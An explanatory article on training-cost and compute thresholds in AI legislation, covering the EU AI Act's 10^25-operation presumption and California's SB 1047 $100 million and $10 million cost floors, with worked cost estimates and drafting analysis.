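# Dollar training-cost thresholds in AI legislation

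## Training runs, their price, and what a legal threshold does

A training-cost threshold limits an AI law's duties to models trained with computing power worth more than a set sum, or to companies that spent more than that sum on training. The best-known figure is $100 million. California's legislature used it in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and New York's legislature used it in the version of the RAISE Act it first passed in 2025. Both states have since switched to thresholds based on a company's yearly revenue. Much of the dispute over the dollar figure is about what goes into a training run and how much careful estimates of its cost can differ.

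### What a training run is

The AI models these laws concern are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement, called the architecture. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a process that repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in response to a large amount of data. For a language model, the data is mostly text. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and a single addition or multiplication is called an operation. Computers mostly do this arithmetic on "floating-point" numbers (a format for handling decimals), so the operations are called floating-point operations, or FLOP.

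Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. It would take more than half a million A100s running at top speed to reach 10^26 operations in a week, the number that recurs in the American bills.

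A developer can calculate the total number of operations before training starts. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, gives the usual rule for language models in its method notes, *Estimation*. The total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The six comes from adding the roughly two operations per parameter needed to pass a token through the model to the roughly four needed for the backward pass, which works out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of 10^26.

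Training comes in stages. Pre-training is the long first run on a huge, general dataset. Fine-tuning trains the resulting model further on a smaller, more carefully selected set, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. People in the field call the later stages post-training.

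Whether a law should count post-training is less settled than it seemed in 2024. That year, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute. The highest share they knew of, excluding a small robotics model, was 14 percent. But they also cited estimates that post-training techniques can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so a count that excludes them misses some of a model's capability. Improvements in capability now come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the scientists' report of that name.

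### From operations to dollars

To turn operations into money one asks how long the chips would be busy and what an hour of a chip costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write the calculation out. In two steps it is:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Chip speed is the peak number of operations per second on the manufacturer's data sheet, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50 percent.

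One of Epoch AI's worked examples is a small run, the training of OpenAI's 2020 image model ImageGPT. OpenAI reported that it took about 2,500 days of work on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, that is 8.1 × 10^21 operations. Applying the formula in reverse converts those operations back to 60,000 chip-hours, which would cost $120,000 at an illustrative $2 an hour.

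For pre-training on the H800, a more recent Nvidia chip, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the cost of the same number of operations varies almost fivefold, from about $120 million to about $560 million for a run of 10^26 operations. The number format also affects cost. Denain and Wu use a peak speed about 50 percent higher for a model trained with shorter, 8-bit numbers. If utilisation stays the same, this cuts the cost per operation by about a third without changing the number of operations. An operation costs more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because chips run at lower utilisation while the model generates its attempts.

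A developer knows how many chip-hours it used and what it paid for them, but outsiders mostly don't. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Researchers then have to estimate the scale of a training run from news reports or test scores, and for its most speculative entries Epoch AI allows an error of a factor of about 31 in either direction. Public cost estimates combine this uncertainty about scale with uncertainty about price.

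### Whose price, and for how much of the work

The formula gives a rental value, which is what a customer would pay a cloud company for the chip-hours. A company that owns its chips spends a different amount. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the owner's cost by amortisation, which counts only the value the hardware loses during the run, and added the cost of electricity. They assumed that chips lose about 28 percent of their value in a year because newer chips offer more computing per dollar. On average, the rental method gave figures about twice as high.

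For a single model the gap can be much wider. Cottier and colleagues put the owner's cost of Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, at $30 million. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put its rental value at $191 million. Cottier and Rahman led the work behind both estimates, so the gap does not reflect a disagreement between research groups. A law with a $100 million threshold would cover Gemini Ultra under the second estimate but not the first.

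Google is an extreme case because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay another company's markup on them. Cottier and colleagues estimated that each generation of these chips cost Google around $5,000 apiece, roughly half what a chip of similar performance would have sold for. They warn that their owner's-cost figures for Google's chips could be off by a factor of five. The dollar amounts are also old. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's estimates, shows the cost of the most expensive run growing roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. The choice of method still matters for any run that costs close to the legal threshold.

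There is also no single rental price. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that real prices were negotiable and could be far below the public list. They used the rate for a three-year commitment as the closest to what developers pay. Buying the hardware outright costs ten to a hundred times the amortised cost, and that figure is a better guide to who can afford to enter the business than to what one run used up.

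The figures so far cover the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Companies first do smaller trial runs, make failed attempts and experiment with data, and they train some models they never release. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes, in total, 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. They also looked at staff pay, which neither the rental nor the amortised figure includes. For the four models they studied, pay for researchers and engineers, including shares in the company, made up 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost.

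Later company-wide estimates make the final run look even smaller. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, which rented nearly all its computing power at the time, spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu estimated that 9.6 percent of this went to final runs. Using spending disclosed in stock-market filings, they estimated the share at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, both Chinese developers.

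These shares don't contradict the earlier multiple of 1.2 to 4. A company's research budget also pays for basic research and for projects that aren't part of any released model, and the earlier multiple rests largely on models from 2020 to 2022. The sample is only three companies, with wide error bars on each, but the direction is clear enough to matter for drafting. At those ratios, a company that spends $100 million on final runs spends between $440 million and $1 billion on research compute, so the same dollar threshold sets a very different bar depending on whether the law counts only the final run or everything.

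### What a threshold decides

A legal threshold determines which developers owe certain duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents to a public authority. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* describes the aim as a threshold that is "clear, measurable, and verifiable" and that correlates with the risk or benefit a policy is about. Arnold, Bullock and other lawyers at LawAI, a research group on AI law, wrote the comments in response to a California policy study.

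A legal threshold picks out models that deserve a closer look, but it does not establish that they are dangerous. Heim and Koessler call a compute threshold an "initial filter", to be followed by tests and risk assessments that determine what the developer must do. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to declaring a model dangerous, since it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Even then, the provider's duties are mostly to investigate and report: it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

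Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the filter makes mistakes in both directions. Some models trained with enormous compute will turn out harmless, and some that were cheap to train could do real damage. They defend it as a practical way to choose which models get an expensive examination, since that choice has to rest on a quantity that is available early and costs little to measure.

Legislators have four kinds of trigger to choose from.

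| Trigger | What it counts | What it attaches to | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | A model | Before the run, as an estimate |
| Training cost | Dollar value of that compute | A model (SB 1047) or a company's spending (RAISE Act, 2025) | Before the run, given a price |
| Revenue | A developer's yearly gross revenue, with its affiliates | A company | After the year closes |
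| Tested capability | Results on tests of what a model can do | A model | Once there is a model to test |

Tested capability is closest to what legislators worry about, such as whether a model can help someone break into computer systems, but it is also the hardest to measure, and its results come late. Heim and Koessler therefore use compute to select which models to test, and only then test their capabilities. Arnold and colleagues likewise call capability evaluations "a particularly promising complement" to compute. Selecting models by compute means that a small but dangerous model is never tested.

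The third column of the table reflects a disagreement over whether a law should attach to models or to companies. A law that attaches to models targets the thing that might cause harm, but a developer may release a dozen versions of one model in a year, and separate paperwork for each adds little. A law that attaches to companies avoids that repetition and can take account of who has the staff to comply, but a company's size may have little to do with its models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047, favored models. According to a summary by the law blog Inside Global Tech, the group warned that thresholds on developer-level properties such as headcount "may inadvertently ignore key players", and suggested that training compute may be the most attractive option. LawAI agreed, but said that this held "at present"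 and that compute should be used together with other measures.

California's legislature went on to use both in SB 53, its 2025 law. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "large frontier developer" as a developer whose model passes the compute threshold and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only these large developers must have a frontier AI framework, the law's name for a safety plan, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

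### "And" and "or"

When a law has both a compute test and a cost test, its coverage depends on whether "and" or "or" joins them. Suppose the thresholds are 10^26 operations and $100 million, and consider three invented models. Model A used 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $150 million. Model B used the same number of operations on cheaper chips and cost $80 million. Model C used only 6 × 10^25 operations but cost $130 million because its hardware was slow and expensive. With "and", the law covers only Model A, and with "or" it covers all three.

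The compute test alone covers models A and B. Adding "and cost more than $100 million" would leave only A, while using "or" instead of "and" would cover A, B and C. For any pair of tests, adding the second with "and" can only remove models from the law's coverage, and adding it with "or" can only bring more in. A developer can stay outside an "and" law by failing whichever test is easier to fail, but it has to fail both to stay outside an "or" law.

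When a law covers only training runs that exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, how much the cost test narrows the law depends on how closely compute and cost move together. They are closely linked, since cost is compute multiplied by a price. Thresholds of $100 million and 10^26 operations correspond to a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. As long as computing costs more than that, the cost test excludes no run that passes the compute test. Once the price drops below it, some runs pass the compute test but fail the cost test.

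Compute is much less closely tied to revenue. A young company with rich investors and few customers can pay for a run of 10^26 operations years before its revenue reaches $500 million, and SB 53 doesn't require it to publish a framework until then.

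## Why the EU AI Act and most national rules count computing operations, not dollars

The first governments to set thresholds for the size of training runs measured them in computing operations rather than dollars. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to Heim and Koessler, companies had to notify the federal government of current or planned training runs above that threshold, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A separate reporting rule covered computing clusters above a certain speed, regardless of their use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the federal threshold.

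The European Union's threshold, 10^25 operations, is ten times lower and still in force. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it. Because capabilities are hard to establish early, a model above the threshold is presumed to have them unless its provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, shows otherwise.

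California's SB 1047 later paired the American compute threshold with a dollar figure. One way to judge the case for using compute alone is to check which of compute's advantages a dollar figure also has.

### How a dollar figure compares

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute has six useful properties. It tracks risk, rises with cost, and is simple to calculate. Developers know it before training and can't easily game it, and outsiders can check it.

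Training compute is linked to risk through scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between compute and a model's prediction error. Models with lower error tend to be more capable. More capable models tend to be more useful to people who want to misuse them, and more people tend to rely on them, so their failures matter more. There are exceptions at every step. Training cost is linked to risk in the same way, because it is compute multiplied by a price, but the price has little to do with what the model can do. Across Denain and Wu's ranges, the cost of the same run varies almost fivefold with no change in the model's capability.

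Operation counts and dollar costs differ most in how they are measured. A developer can count operations without knowing any price, but calculating a dollar cost also requires a price. For a company that owns its chips, that price depends on the accounting method, which is why the two estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra were so far apart. A law can prescribe one method, but somebody still has to establish the price.

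A developer can estimate both operations and dollar cost before a large training run, because it plans its compute in advance and can multiply the planned operations by an expected price. The dollar estimate is less certain if rental prices change during a run that lasts months, unless the company has a fixed-price contract.

Heim and Koessler argue that a cloud company could confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing proprietary details. It also knows what it charged, so an outsider could in principle check the cost of a rented training run too. But that price is a trade secret of both companies, and the public price list is a poor guide to it. When a developer trains on its own chips, no other company has a bill for the run. Developers often keep their compute figures secret too, but a regulator needs to see less to check operations than to check cost.

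A developer that wants to stay under a compute threshold generally has to accept a weaker model. Under a dollar threshold, it can cut its costs through a discount, a cheaper region or cheaper hardware without making the model less capable. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but they regard this as gradual technical progress rather than evasion.

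A smaller problem is that a change in exchange rates could move a training run across a $100 million threshold. A run that costs €95 million is worth $95 million when a euro buys one dollar and $104.5 million when it buys $1.10. Electricity and chip rental prices also vary by country, while the number of operations in a run does not, which suits a law covering 27 member states and developers based outside them. Currency alone would not be a good reason to reject a money test, though, because a law can specify an exchange rate and a date, and the AI Act already uses companies' worldwide turnover to limit fines.

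The remaining property is tracking cost, which a dollar figure does by definition. Heim and Koessler count this property in compute's favor because it keeps the burden on well-resourced developers and off small ones. Belfield (2024) similarly argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that an organization's capacity to undergo regulatory scrutiny probably rises with its resources, and that compliance would cost little compared with development. So supporters of compute thresholds use compute partly as a proxy for money. A dollar figure directly addresses the problem that this proxy gets worse as computing becomes cheaper. Heim and Koessler accept that a fixed compute threshold may then come to cover developers with fewer resources.

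### What the Commission counts

Article 51 gives a number but no detailed method of counting. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplied a method in July 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

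As a general rule, providers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This is broader than Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training, and it follows an explanatory passage in the Act that lists fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model). Providers count all compute that directly updates the parameters. They also count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including data they discard. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. If it starts from another model's parameters or merges them in, it also counts the compute used to train those parameters.

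Providers may leave out of the count safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them. They may also leave out the training of helper models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, gets a more consequential exemption. The compute used to train the "parent" model doesn't count toward the new model's total. Suppose a company trains a parent with 5 × 10^25 operations, then uses 5 × 10^24 to distill a smaller model from it, including the compute for generating the parent's outputs. The smaller model stays below the presumption's threshold of 10^25, even though its parent used five times that amount.

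A cost threshold would need the same kind of list, because its drafters would also have to decide whether failed experiments and parent models belong in the total. Counting operations saves no work at this stage, but it does remove the complication of number formats. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever format the chips use, so training with shorter numbers lowers the cost without changing the count.

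Providers can estimate total training compute from chip use or from the model's size and the amount of training data, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 operations might therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Heim and Koessler are not very concerned about this imprecision because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, so 30 percent was a little over two months' growth.

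The provider must estimate training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the provider keeps monitoring its compute in case later training takes the total over the threshold. A provider can argue in its notification that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Planned safeguards don't help its case because, in the Commission's view, a model still poses the risks that its safeguards are meant to reduce.

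### The lower threshold and the rule for modified models

The guidelines also use compute to determine whether a model is "general-purpose" at all. Under the indicative test, a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. Providers of these models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data.

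To reach the number, the Commission started from a passage in the Act that describes models with at least a billion parameters as general, and estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size. One had 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of text, which gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The other seven fell between 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^23. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, records that the draft had proposed a lower figure, 10^22. The Commission explained that several of the small models behind the draft came from academic groups and non-profits, and it no longer thought them representative of what the Act should cover.

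Even at the higher figure, the test is broad. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level of compute and another 126 that might reach it. The test is only indicative, however. A model that plays chess or transcribes speech falls outside the Act's definition even if training it took 10^24 operations, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

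A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise.

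The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed number would treat small and large models differently. It acknowledges that few modifications currently come close to the threshold. Under these rules, when the original provider trains a model further, the added compute counts toward that model's total and never makes it a new model.

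### Efficiency gains and reasoning models

The oldest objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. In a 2024 critique, Hooker questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that the relationship between compute and risk may shift gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust, and that a threshold used as a first filter can tolerate some error.

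The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a model of a given capability now needs fewer operations. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because otherwise the law covers smaller and smaller companies. Evidence that models just above the line are harmless would also be a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler list all three considerations and say the right direction isn't obvious. They mention "effective compute", which adjusts the count for algorithmic progress, as a better proxy for risk, but it is much harder to measure.

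Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, pose a newer difficulty for compute thresholds. Their abilities come partly from heavy reinforcement learning and partly from the computing they do on each question. The Commission's method counts the reinforcement learning but not the computing done after release to answer users' questions, which a test of training cost would also miss. Heim and Koessler's argument also relies on scaling laws that describe pre-training. Their case therefore looks weaker for today's models than for those of 2024, although they anticipated that other measures would matter more if the scaling laws stopped holding.

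A dollar threshold would have the slight advantage of giving more weight to reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training and costs more per operation. But it costs more because the chips are less busy, so the extra weight may not match the extra capability.

Compute thresholds should have a limited role. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and, like Heim and Koessler, would use it only as a first filter. They prefer to use capability tests to decide whether a model needs additional safety measures. They think direct estimates of risk would be better still in principle, but are too unreliable to depend on. The EU Act fits this approach fairly well, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations and a provider can contest the presumption above it. A statute with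 a hard cutoff and no power of designation gives regulators no way to correct for cases where compute is a poor guide to a model's danger.

### The EU figure so far

Article 51 of the Act directs the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany already wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

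An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April, the Commission had still not committed to a change, and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, but the threshold is still 10^25 operations in the Commission's online copy of the amended text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*).

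Many models are reaching the EU threshold because the largest training runs have grown so quickly. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, those of 2026 would use 64 times as many operations as GPT-4, or about 1.3 × 10^27, which is more than a hundred times the threshold. The presumption would then cover many models well behind the most advanced, which fits poorly with the Act's own definition of the class. Raising the threshold would restore the fit, but it would also remove the presumption from models more capable than any the legislators had seen.

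### Other national rules

In September 2024, Belfield described compute as the main emerging basis for extra scrutiny of AI models and 10^26 operations as the emerging standard. His examples were the American order, the EU Act, a draft Chinese AI law and the work of the UK's AI Safety Institute. Of the four, only the EU Act is a statute. The American order is no longer in force, and the British institute was set up to test models, not to enforce a statute. The Chinese text was an early draft that, according to Heim and Koessler, made training compute one of several criteria for identifying "critical AI".

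South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also attaches safety duties to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. Separately, it uses sales and user numbers to help determine which foreign companies must appoint a local representative. None of these measures uses the cost of training to decide which models it covers.

### Where money enters the EU Act

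The EU does use money to set penalties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also evaluate models and restrict their market access. For prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring, the limits are 7 percent of turnover or €35 million, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

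The Act sets lower maximum fines for small companies. For breaches of its transparency duties, which include labeling deepfakes, the maximum is normally €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* notes that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies and to small mid-caps, which are slightly larger. A small company with €20 million in turnover therefore faces a maximum of €600,000 instead of €15 million.

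Providers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but under the Commission's guidelines they lose this exemption if they charge any amount for commercial use or for access to the model. Systemic-risk models don't qualify even when they are free.

Turnover works for fines partly because the Commission sets a fine after a breach, when the company's accounts for the previous year already exist. But a provider has to know whether it is covered before training begins, when the planned number of operations is easier to establish than the cost.

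## California's SB 1047 adds a $100 million cost floor in 2024

SB 1047 had no training-cost threshold when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in early 2024. Wiener wanted the developers of the largest AI models to guard against "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the version that reached the governor, required developers to protect a model from theft, be able to shut it down and adopt a written safety protocol before they began training it. Developers then had to test the model before release, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

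These duties applied only to developers of a "covered model". The definition of that term changed three times between March and August.

| Version (2024) | When a newly trained model is covered | When a fine-tuned model counts as a new one |
|---|---|---|
| March 20 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | No compute figure |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | More than 25 percent of the original model's training compute |
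| June 18 committee amendments | The same, but an agency may change the compute figure from 2027 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, also adjustable from 2027 |
| August, as passed | The same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

### March: operations or similar performance

The March version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order. It also covered a model trained with less compute if it could reasonably be expected to do as well on common benchmarks (standardized tests for comparing models) as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

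The performance test used 2024 models as a fixed benchmark, so as algorithms improved, the bill would have covered models trained with less compute. For example, if a developer in 2027 used only 3 × 10^25 operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26, the bill would have covered the new model too.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2 hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), includes Wiener's explanation for choosing 10^26 operations. He said that the largest models so far had used about 10^25, and that safety tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities. He said nobody could rule out such capabilities in the next generation without testing it. The committee added that only a handful of organizations could reach 10^26 operations.

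The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, replied that such thresholds "will become obsolete within a year". It also said size was a bad measure of risk because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted in the performance test, and Wiener promised to make the definition clearer.

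An exemption limited the burden of a broad definition at this stage. If a developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, it could certify this to the state and avoid most of the other duties. Later drafts called this the "limited duty exemption".

### June: "and" replaces "or"

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, still without a cost test. By then, startups, academics and open-source developers were complaining to Wiener about the bill. He soon announced that a covered model would also have to cost at least $100 million to train. He wanted the bill to be "light touch". "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to *Wiener*, a report on the announcement in the newsletter Transformer.

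The June 5 text narrowed the bill's coverage in two ways. It dropped the performance test, which had covered models that achieved the same results with less compute. It also required the compute to be worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed, which excluded models that passed 10^26 operations for less than that.

The cost test was easier to explain to people outside the largest companies. Few founders could say how many operations their next model would take, but almost all of them, like university researchers, knew whether they had $100 million to spend on computing for it. Most people could therefore check for themselves whether their model would fall below the cost threshold.

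Supporters cited the $100 million threshold as evidence that the bill was narrow. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, sought to correct "misconception" about the bill. Its first evidence that the requirements were "not onerous" was that they affected only models costing more than $100 million in computing power. The campaign's website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that "the vast majority of startups are not covered by the bill". Fortune (2024) reported that the bill's drafters considered the threshold a fairly simple, narrow target.

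Supporters were less clear about whether the $100 million floor was a separate test or just an estimate of the cost of reaching the compute threshold. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Assembly committee that models trained with more than 10^26 operations "would cost at least $100 million to develop". As long as that was true, the promise to startups exempted no models that the compute test would have covered. An answer on the campaign website added to the confusion by describing the bill as covering "other models with similar capabilities" after the drafters had dropped that wording.

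### Who could change which number

The Assembly committee's amendments removed the limited duty exemption. The committee thought it made little sense to treat large models as inherently risky and then exempt some of them entirely. It also thought the procedure was confusing, because a developer had to judge a model's capabilities before the model existed. Without the exemption, the bill relied almost entirely on its definition of a covered model to exclude harmless models.

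The committee also worried that the 10^26 threshold would become outdated. Better data and designs might make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, leaving the threshold too high, or models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless and so common that checking them would overwhelm the regulator. Its amendments therefore required a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, to update the compute figures by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

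By August the legislature had moved this power to the existing Government Operations Agency. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry and the open-source community, would have to approve any change to the thresholds. The agency would have to consider how much compute had gone into models found likely to cause critical harm, what thresholds federal law used, and what academics, companies and open-source developers thought. If the agency missed the deadline, the original figures would stay in force.

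Apart from a yearly inflation adjustment, only the legislature could change the $100 million floor; the agency could not. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the sponsors' walkthrough of the August text, states this twice.

The fixed $100 million floor limited the agency's ability to cover more models by lowering the compute threshold. Suppose computing costs $2 per 10^18 operations, so that $100 million buys 5 × 10^25. The agency could cover more models by lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations. Lowering it further would add none, because any model trained with less compute would cost less than $100 million. If the price fell to 50 cents, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 operations, and lowering the threshold from 10^26 would not add any newly trained models. The agency could always exempt more models by raising the threshold.

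A startup worried about regulation would want the fixed $100 million figure, since a new regulator could not gradually extend the law to small companies. But the regulator also could not respond if cheap models became dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its analysis that if the cost of training a 10^26 model fell below $100 million, and such models proved broadly capable of causing critical harms, the cost threshold "may need to be updated through legislative action". The analysis does not develop this point, which appears fourteen pages after it presents the fixed figure as a reassurance.

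### The $10 million floor for fine-tuning

Further training can make a model quite different, so the bill had to settle when a company that trains someone else's covered model becomes responsible for the result. Under the June 5 text, the company became responsible when the extra training used more than 25 percent of the original model's compute. The committee replaced that percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

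For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, the percentage rule would have set a threshold of about 2.5 × 10^25, close to the fixed one. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it would have set the threshold at 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the fixed one. The European Commission later chose a fraction for its own rule on modified models.

The committee was dissatisfied with its threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations because fine-tuning can change a model's behavior with very little compute. It compared leaked and possibly unreliable figures, which put GPT-4's training text at 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee estimated that those examples contain roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training text. If other people modified a model using less compute than the threshold,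 the original developer remained responsible for the safety of the result, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee this.

The June amendments also left fine-tuning without a dollar floor. In July, Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in many AI startups, that the bill exempted models costing less than $100 million. The firm replied in a letter on August 2 that the fine-tuning rule applied "regardless of training costs" and that the new regulator could change the rule's compute threshold after 2027 (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). This objection was fair, because a regulator that lowered the threshold far enough could have reached companies with modest budgets.

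The August text closed the gap by also requiring the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. At the prices of the time, this excluded hardly anyone who met the compute threshold. At the prices Denain and Wu later used, 3 × 10^25 operations cost between $36 million and $168 million. The price of computing would have had to fall to about 33 cents per 10^18 operations before the $10 million floor began to exclude developers who met that threshold. The floor was immediately useful because it stopped the agency from bringing in small companies by lowering the compute figure. The sponsors could now say that anyone who fine-tuned a model with less than $10 million worth of compute "has no obligations under the bill".

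The drafters seem to have made a mistake when they added the new floor, because they put the same phrase into the definition of a "covered model derivative", the bill's term for modified copies for which the original developer remained responsible. Under the literal wording, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was therefore neither a new covered model nor, under that clause, a derivative of the old one. The sponsors' walkthrough describes a derivative as a copy or modified version, which is presumably what the drafters meant. A court might have read it that way too, since the bill called for a liberal interpretation in line with its purposes.

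### Did "and" gut the bill?

People who wanted strong regulation disagreed about how much the June amendments had weakened the bill. The harshest critics said the amendments had gutted it by requiring a model to exceed both the compute threshold and the $100 million cost threshold. Before June, the bill would have covered more models as developers learned to do more with less compute. Critics argued that it would now cover fewer as computing got cheaper, because developers could train larger and more capable models for $100 million and remain exempt. In their view, the 10^26 figure was already close to irrelevant. A few months earlier, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, had roughly estimated that a run of that size would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips.

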